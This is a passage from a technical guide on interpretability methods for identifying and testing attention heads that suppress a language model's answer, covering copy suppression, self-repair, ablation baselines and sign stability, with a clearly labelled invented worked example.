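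Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by patching the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. For four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), this caused a significant drop in the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the technique into a general way of stating and testing claims about which paths carry a behaviour.

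The meaning of "direct" depends on what the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues froze attention heads but let MLP layers respond. If the suppressor in the example were an MLP layer, their procedure would give the promoter a direct effect of 1.5 instead of 3. This could matter in practice, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that late MLP layers lower the top-ranked token's score. To measure only what a component writes, the experimenter must freeze the MLP layers too.

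An alternative that takes less compute is to multiply the component's output by the unembedding, holding the final normalisation fixed. This gives the direct effect relative to a zero baseline without a patched run.

### What the negative name mover heads do

After finding heads 10.7 and 11.10 by path patching, Wang and colleagues tested how the heads affect the score of a name they attend to. They took the model's state at a name's position after the first MLP layer and passed it through a head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. For the ordinary name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time. For 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the head's output before scoring, and the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. These two heads therefore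 lower the score of a name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge, since a confident wrong answer is costly in training. McDougall and colleagues later gave a fuller account of head 10.7, which they call copy suppression:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head writes against the word, which lowers its logit.

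Whether head 10.7 suppresses the right answer depends on whether that answer repeats an earlier word. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and the head helps the right answer, "war", by lowering the score of "love". In the indirect object task, the right answer repeats an earlier word, so the same operation lowers the right answer's score.

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to check the last two steps. When they simulated attention to a single token, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most in 84.7 per cent of cases across the vocabulary. When they simulated a confident prediction of a single token, the head attended most strongly to that token in 95.7 per cent of cases.

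They also measured how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. At each position, they selected the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They kept only the part of the head's output from each of these tokens that lowered that token's own score, and replaced the rest of the output with averages. On ordinary web text, the resulting KL divergence from the normal model was 76.9 per cent lower than when they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect.

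The 76.9 per cent figure depends on the metric, and the share was only 45 per cent when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss on each word. Keeping just one of the mechanism's two parts also preserved more than half of the KL effect for many other late heads, so a fairly high score is not unusual. Head 10.7 still had the highest score of the heads compared. This result and the evidence from its weights strongly support the view that copy suppression is its main function.

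In another experiment, McDougall and colleagues tested what makes the two heads attend to "Mary". They replaced the input that the heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding input from a sentence about three unrelated people. Attention to "Mary" then exceeded attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so the heads' preference for the right answer had almost vanished. The heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers have already promoted it, just as the suppressor in the worked example responds to the promoter.

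McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part along the direction that raises Mary's logit and the remainder. The remainder mattered slightly more for head 10.7's attention, but they did not identify what it contains.

Further training on the task does not remove the negative name movers. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object sentences for up to 100 passes through the data. The average logit difference rose to 26.8, and the negative name movers also grew stronger. Copy suppression could explain part of this, because stronger name movers would make the negative heads respond more even if the negative heads' weights stayed the same. The fine-tuning results don't show how much of the growth came from that response and how much from changes in the negative heads themselves.

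### When a suppressor falls silent

Based on what the promoter writes, removing it in the worked example should lower the output by 3, but the output falls by only 1.5. The drop is smaller because the suppressor has nothing left to suppress once the promoter is gone. This can look as if another component repaired half of the damage, but no component took over the promoter's role.

Researchers count this as self-repair, along with cases where a backup component starts doing the missing work. The two can change the output by the same amount. The table compares the suppressor with a hypothetical backup that writes nothing when the promoter is present and +1.5 when the promoter is absent.

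| | Output with the promoter | Output without it | Effect of removing it while the promoter is present | Effect of removing it after the promoter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

Both components' outputs rise by 1.5 when the promoter is ablated. Freezing either component at its old output would remove that increase, so a freezing test shows that a component is responsible for the repair but not which kind of repair it is. To distinguish the two kinds, the experimenter needs either the component's signed output or its own effect, measured before and after the ablation.

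McDougall and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2 small by ablating the name movers and measuring how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 per cent of the total change. Other heads, the backups, had no large negative contribution before the ablation and began to help after it. When name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore both weakens the suppression and makes the backup heads contribute more.

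This explains why head 10.7's negative effect disappears when researchers ablate the name movers. It does not explain why the effect becomes slightly positive.

Suppressors can also compensate for one another. Suppose two suppressors act in turn, and each cancels half of the lead it receives. A promoter writes 3, the first suppressor writes −1.5, the second writes −0.75, and the final lead is 0.75. If the experimenter removes the first suppressor, the second receives a lead of 3 and cancels 1.5, which leaves 1.5. The first suppressor's total effect is therefore 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, half of what it writes. Removing both raises the lead to 3, so their joint effect is −2.25.

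Heads 10.7 and 11.10 seem to work this way. McDougall and colleagues note that once 10.7 has lowered a word's score, 11.10 lowers it less, and that when 10.7 is ablated, 11.10 often suppresses the word instead. On web text, up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss ran through 11.10. Ablating one suppressor can therefore understate how strongly its own output suppresses an answer.

### How much of the damage models repair

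When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, an extreme case of self-repair. Four of the eight backup heads closely resembled ordinary name movers. In the same model, Gong and colleagues measured a drop of 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68.

When Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their old outputs after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution. Other components may have compensated for the freeze in turn, so self-repair can also affect the results of this test.

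Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because it trains a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, which they named the Hydra effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which casts doubt on the dropout explanation. Ablating a layer typically affected only a few later ones.

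Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes restored more than the ablated head had contributed. In those cases the head's total effect has the opposite sign to its direct effect, as with the suppressor that subtracts four thirds of what the promoter writes.

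One mechanism they describe is anti-erasure, in which a component that normally erases part of what an earlier component wrote stops doing so when that write is gone. If the later component erases 70 per cent of the write, the net change from ablating the earlier component is only 30 per cent of its direct effect. Another mechanism is the final normalisation, which rescales everything that remains after an ablation.

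In a more recent measurement, Oskin added up the direct contributions of the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to each predicted token, then removed those components all at once. The token's logit fell by 42, 50 and 47 per cent of that sum, respectively. He attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining components.

These figures come only from the model that Oskin trained himself, and they use raw logits, which also shift with the normalisation. On OpenAI's GPT-2 the same ratio was negative, which he treats as a failure of the raw logit as a measure. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the repair came from backups and how much from suppressors contributing less. In Oskin's model, the contributions against a predicted token add up to twenty times the net contribution, so even a small reduction in them could account for the repair.

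### Removing a component twice

Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model are not always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that never does anything.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, such as the three name movers. The score is

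$$\text{growth} = \text{size of effect with the primary set removed} - \text{size of effect with it present}.$$

The size is a squared measure of the change in the whole output, weighted by the model's normal probabilities. A component that matters equally in both states scores 0. The backup in the earlier table has a positive score because its effect grows from 0 to 1.5.

This growth identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small much better than single ablation does (0.941 against 0.603, where 0.5 is chance), as described in the section on replacement values. The best gradient-based score from the intact model gave 0.665. Measuring only how much each head mattered after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after removal.

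The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the model. Using the 16 closest matches as the primary set gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the score for the true name movers to 0.983, so the rescaling from normalisation was obscuring the backup signal rather than creating it.

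The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Growth had a positive rank correlation with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In all eight other models, the heads selected by growth completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

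For someone studying inhibition, the bottom of the ranking may be as useful as the top. The suppressor in the table has an effect of −1.5 while the promoter is present and 0 afterwards, so the size of its effect shrinks and its growth is negative. Gong and colleagues look only for positive growth. A strongly negative score would identify components whose effects depend on the primary set, and the signed logit difference would then show which of them had suppressed the answer. This second check is needed because a helpful component that relies on the primary set would also score negatively.

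### When a direct readout shows more suppression than patching

A direct readout and patching can disagree for reasons other than later components reacting to the patch. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting, used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at successive points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the last layer widened the wrong answer's lead over the right one by about 9 percentage points of probability, and the MLP layer after them added about 8. Activation patching showed only traces of this effect, most clearly in one late head that lowered the normalised score by 10 to 15 per cent.

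The paper concludes that patching is less precise at isolating suppression. Self-repair can explain little of the discrepancy, because hardly anything comes after the last layer's heads and only the normalisation comes after its MLP. The two measurements also differed in other ways:

| | Logit lens | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those the model got wrong | Those where the right count scored above the average of its main rivals |
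| Comparison | The stream before and after a component writes | The component's output on the clean and corrupted prompts |
| Metric | Probability of the model's answer minus that of the right one | Logit of the right count minus the average of its main rivals |

The second row could matter most. Qwen2.5-3B tends to answer "1" whatever the word, and patching between prompts misses a component that always pushes towards "1", as the section on corrupted prompts explained, while the logit lens registers that push in full. The lens's metric also rises when a component promotes "1" without lowering the right count, so part of what the paper calls suppression may be promotion of the wrong answer. It would help to distinguish these explanations by zero-ablating or mean-ablating the late components on the prompts the model gets wrong, and recording the logits of "1" and the right count separately.

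## Testing one suspected inhibitor from start to finish

Suppose a search over the 144 heads of a small model finds one head, H, that seems to work against the right name in the indirect object task, because noising it raises the right name's lead over its rival. This section describes the tests needed to turn that observation into a claim others can check. The numbers for H are invented.

### Decisions before looking at signs

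The experimenter first writes down what "inhibits" means in this test, which is that H lowers the right name's score because of the names in the sentence. Most other choices follow from that claim. The clean prompts are ordinary sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. The reference value is H's output at the last position of the corrupted prompt, the main test is noising, and the main metric is the logit difference. The experimenter also writes down what would count against the claim, such as an interval that includes zero. Three reference values, two directions and three metrics give up to eighteen effects, and someone who looks at them all before choosing can usually find a negative one.

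H can't be tested on the same prompts that were used to pick it out. If none of the 144 heads had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate would still be about −0.26 on average. *Copying Before Suppression* avoids this problem by using three stages. The first keeps heads whose replacement raises both the right name's margin and its probability, the second ranks them on separate prompts, and the third measures their effects without changing the list.

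It also helps to check that the code replaces only one head's output. In an attention layer, an output matrix mixes the heads' results before the layer adds them to the residual stream. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removes a little of every head's output. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way barely correlated (0.057) with the effects of zeroing the slice before mixing, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

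### One head through every test

In the clean run, the logit for "Mary" is 3.0 above the logit for "John", and the probability of "Mary" is 0.71. The table gives H's average effect over 200 new prompts, with "Mary" standing for the right name and "John" for the rival. The experimenter suspects that H responds to P, an earlier head that promotes the right name.

| Test of H | Mary's logit | John's logit | Logit difference | Mary's log-probability |
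|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: noising, unrelated names | −1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.23 |
| Zero ablation | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.25 |
| Mean ablation, over ordinary sentences | −1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.23 |
| Noising, with the names' roles swapped | −1.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 | −0.24 |
| Denoising, unrelated names | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.95 |
| Denoising, with H's output from a sentence about other people | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
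| Direct effect: noising, later components frozen | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.26 |
| Noising after P has been noised | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.25 |
| Main test on 23 other heads from the same two layers | | | −0.5 to +0.6 | |

In the main test, the logit difference has a 95 per cent interval of −1.34 to −1.06. John's logit doesn't move, so H suppresses Mary rather than promoting John. Zero ablation shows that H also lowers both names' logits by 0.2, which leaves the logit difference unchanged. Mean ablation matches the main test because the sentences use many different names, so H's average output favours neither Mary nor John. For the same reason, this row doesn't show whether H suppresses the right name more than usual.

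Swapping the roles more than doubles the effect on the logit difference, but only because the inserted output also lowers John.

The denoising effect matches the direct effect, but the main test gives a smaller effect because later heads in the clean run offset a fifth of what H writes. In the corrupted run, those heads have no prediction of "Mary" to respond to, so they do not offset H's output.

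The second denoising test is a control on the inserted output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control, with inserted activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. Any effect that survives there cannot depend on the particular tokens. Here, H's effect on Mary's logit disappears, which supports the claim that the effect depends on the names. Mary's log-probability still falls by 0.45, because the patch removes H's suppression of the names the model was predicting in the corrupted run.

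The next step is to patch H and P together. Noising H raises the logit difference from 3.0 to 4.2, noising P lowers it to 1.4, and noising both gives 1.8. With P noised, H's effect is therefore 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, so two thirds of the original −1.2 depends on P. Log-probability would have hidden this dependence, because H's effect on it is nearly the same whether or not P is noised. The model is less certain of "Mary" without P, which leaves the log-probability of "Mary" further below its maximum and able to rise more.

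Heimersheim and Nanda note that two arrangements look the same under patching of whole components. P may act on the output only through H, or it may act directly while H reads P and cancels part of its signal. Path patching distinguishes them. Here, patching only the path from P to H raises the logit difference from 3.0 to 3.8, and P also has a positive direct effect, so the second arrangement is correct. Noising an unrelated head instead of P should leave H's effect near −1.2.

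Real suppressors do not always depend on a promoter in this way. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave Pythia models labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a new pair. Wang sorted heads into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which oppose it, then ablated each group on 500 new prompts. In the 410-million-parameter model, zeroing the writers on one task lowered the right label's lead by 0.25, zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both left it almost unchanged. The joint effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, so these cancellers mostly reduce the right label's lead whether or not the writers are active.

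The last row compares H with the other 23 heads in its layer and the next. None has an effect as negative as H's −1.2. With only 24 heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, and resampling the same heads a thousand times would not lower it.

A comparison with other heads is necessary because ablating almost anything can have an effect. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that restoring five selected heads shifted the preference between two answers by 21.4 per cent, against 2.1 per cent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The selected heads stand out much more here than in the 4-billion-parameter model described earlier. In contrast, when Park and colleagues tried mean ablation in preliminary experiments, the score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they ablated a set of reasoning heads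 or a set of heads from the base model, so the drop isn't evidence of an effect specific to the reasoning heads.

A head can also have a larger effect than random heads without being specific to the task. Huang selected five heads on half the prompts of a copying task. Zeroing each one separately on the other half lowered the right answer's log-probability by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. But Huang also compared how much more the heads affected copying than arithmetic, and this difference was not clearly larger for the selected heads than for random ones (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

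The results support the claim that, on indirect object sentences, head H lowers the right name's logit by 1.2 on average (95 per cent interval 1.06 to 1.34) relative to H's output on sentences with three unrelated names, and that about two thirds of this effect depends on head P. They don't support the broader claim that H is an inhibitory head, because nobody has tested it on another task. In Han-yu Wang's study, a group of cancellers from one of the rule tasks supported the right answer on an antonym task.

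### When the tests disagree

H gave a negative logit difference in every main comparison, but many heads will not. Four patterns are common enough to be worth recognising.

| Pattern of effects | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Negative against zero, positive against the mean | The head writes against the answer on most prompts, but less on this one | Measure the effect of the mean output itself against zero, and check which prompts and positions the mean covers |
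| Negative under noising, nil under denoising | The head weakens a signal that is missing from the corrupted run | Denoise the supposed source of the signal first, then the head |
| Nil in logit difference, negative in log-probability | The head lowers both candidates or raises a third token | Compare each token's logit with the vocabulary average, and list the top tokens in both runs |
| Negative direct effect, nil total effect | Later components offset what the head writes | Freeze later heads and MLP layers in turn, then ablate the head together with whichever one reacts |

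These explanations are only first guesses. The first pattern may instead arise because zero is an unfamiliar input that disrupts later layers. If the negative effect against zero disappears when the experimenter freezes those layers, this disruption is the better explanation.

The last pattern can also arise when the two effects use different reference values. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For one pair of answers, the last MLP layer made the largest direct contribution to the score (5.60 units), but replacing its output with the one from the worse answer had almost no effect.

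Nadaf attributes such gaps to parallel paths that compensate for the patched component. Compensation can explain little of the gap here, as in the letter-counting study, because almost nothing comes after the last MLP layer. It seems more likely that the layer contributes about the same amount to both answers. An experimenter should measure the direct and total effects against the same reference value before looking for compensation.

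### Prompts with opposite signs

An average effect near zero can mean that a component does nothing, or that it helps on some prompts and harms on others. If a head has an effect of +1 on 100 prompts and −1 on another 100, its average effect is 0, with a confidence interval of about ±0.14. Adding more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't show that there are two groups.

The spread is often large in real experiments. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers in Mistral 7B and found an average effect of 0.32 on one category of factual queries, with a reported spread of ±0.96. If the effects were roughly normally distributed, they would be negative on about 37 per cent of the queries.

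In a related case from Han-yu Wang's results, zeroing writers and cancellers together on the second rule task lowered the right label's average lead by 0.14 in the smallest model but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Small gains in the lead must have flipped more answers from wrong to right than losses flipped from right to wrong, while larger losses on other examples pulled the average down.

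The experimenter should therefore report how many prompts have each sign. H's effect on the logit difference is negative on 177 of the 200 prompts, or 88.5 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 83 to 92 per cent. Effects near zero should go in a third group, with a cut-off chosen in advance, or trivial fluctuations will count as much as strong effects. It is also useful to report the average size of the effects in each group.

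Patching the same prompt twice gives the same result, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Both intervals assume that the prompts are independent, which may not hold if they come from a few templates. Wu and colleagues found that different templates for the same task activate different circuits. In one example, they took a patch from a circuit found on another sentence, and it encouraged singular verbs when it was meant to encourage plural ones. If 200 prompts come from 15 templates, resampling whole templates to calculate the intervals is safer than resampling single prompts.

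If both signs are common, the experimenter next looks for a difference between the prompts with positive effects and those with negative effects, such as the order of the names or whether the model answered correctly. The experimenter then has to test that difference on new prompts, since almost any two groups differ in something.

### Sign changes between samples

Even an average can change sign when the prompts change. For the 2025 shared task on finding circuits, Nikankin and colleagues scored every edge on ten samples of data. In GPT-2 on the indirect object task, 9.1 per cent of edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. In Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5 per cent did.

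These percentages do not directly give the risk for a strong suspect like H. They include edges with average scores as small as 0.000001, which change sign easily. They also depend on the number of samples. An edge that is negative on one sample in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of showing both signs in ten samples. The scores are also gradient estimates rather than measured patching effects.

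Méloux and colleagues found that exact scores in GPT-2 small varied less across prompts than estimated ones. The standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their average, while that of a simple gradient estimate often exceeded its average. If the scores were normally distributed, these ratios would give the opposite sign from the average on about 2 per cent of prompts for exact scores and at least 16 per cent for the gradient estimate. When a gradient method identifies a suppressor, it is therefore safer to patch it exactly before relying on its sign.

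To remove unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew ten new datasets from the original one, each the same size and sampled with replacement, and scored every edge on each dataset. They then calculated

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\mu$ is the edge's average score over the ten datasets and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. They kept an edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on the same side as the average.

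This interval is too narrow to support a claim about sign. The standard deviation of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ understates that uncertainty. Suppose an edge's bootstrap scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The filter's interval runs from 0.38 to 1.62, although about one resampled dataset in six would give a negative score. With 100 resampled datasets, the interval would shrink to between 0.80 and 1.20 without any new data. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, which correctly leaves the sign uncertain. An experimenter can also report the share of resampled datasets that give each sign. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples for judging whether a circuit is stable, and that seems a sensible minimum here too.

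The filter did help with its original purpose, improving the circuits' performance score (CPR) on the validation data in all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened the match to the full model (CMD) in four of the six, so discarding unstable edges does not always give a better description of the model.

Resampling does not remove a sign's dependence on the baseline. The hypothetical head with an effect of −1.0 against zero and +0.6 against the mean could show both effects on every sample, so both would pass the filter. To detect this, the experimenter has to vary the method as well as the prompts. *CIRCUS* (2026) does something similar for circuit pruning, scoring each edge by the share of pruning settings under which it survives. For a suspected suppressor, the equivalent score is the share of reference values, directions and metrics that give a negative effect. This share depends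 on which options the experimenter includes, so it is better to report the whole list than only the percentage.

### Moving the component in small steps

Patching compares two values of a component's output and skips everything between them. A graded test fills in the gap. The experimenter sets the output to

$$v(\alpha) = r + \alpha\,(a - r)$$

and raises $\alpha$ from 0, which gives the reference value $r$, to 1, which gives the actual output $a$. Everything later in the run recomputes at each step. The table shows the logit difference for H and for a second invented head.

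| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head H | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Second head | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.25 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

H lowers the logit difference by the same amount at each step, so the sign of its effect does not depend on how far the output moves. The second head raises the difference at first and lowers it later, so it would look supportive on a prompt where it is only a quarter as active. If a curve rose and then fell back to its starting point, the measured effect would be zero, even though the component changes the logit difference in between.

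Nadaf ran a related test by adding an agreement direction to a reward model's residual stream at strengths from −2 to 2. In one model, the reward rose almost linearly with strength. This supports a positive sign for that direction within the tested range, but not beyond it. Another limitation of using intermediate values is that the model may never produce them on a real prompt. If the curve bends, the experimenter should look for real prompts on which the component has an intermediate output and check whether its effect has the predicted sign there.

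A gradient method can follow a similar path with less compute, but the weight it gives each step can change the sign. Wu and colleagues' method moves the whole input from corrupted to clean, multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change during that step, and adds the results. Integrated gradients, the older method they compare it with, instead multiplies each gradient by an equal share of the component's total change. Suppose there are ten steps and the component rises by 1, all of it in the last step. The gradient is +1 for the first nine steps and −1 for the last. Integrated gradients gives (9 − 1)/10 = +0.8, while the newer method gives −1. The component only moved when a rise lowered the metric, so the negative sign is correct. Because other components also change along this path, the result can still differ from the graded test's, which moves only one component.

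### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see which choices affect the sign. For a suspected suppressor, the report should include:

- the exact claim, and whether the experimenter fixed the main test before seeing any effects;
- the prompts and templates, and which of them served to select the component;
- the reference value, the positions it covers, the run edited and the order of subtraction;
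- the raw effect on each token's logit, on the logit difference and on the right answer's log-probability, each with an interval;
- the number of prompts with a negative, positive or negligible effect;
- the same effects for comparable components;
- every alternative test, including those that gave a different sign.

The last item is the easiest to leave out. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings, and a suppressor that appears only against one reference value is such a mechanism.
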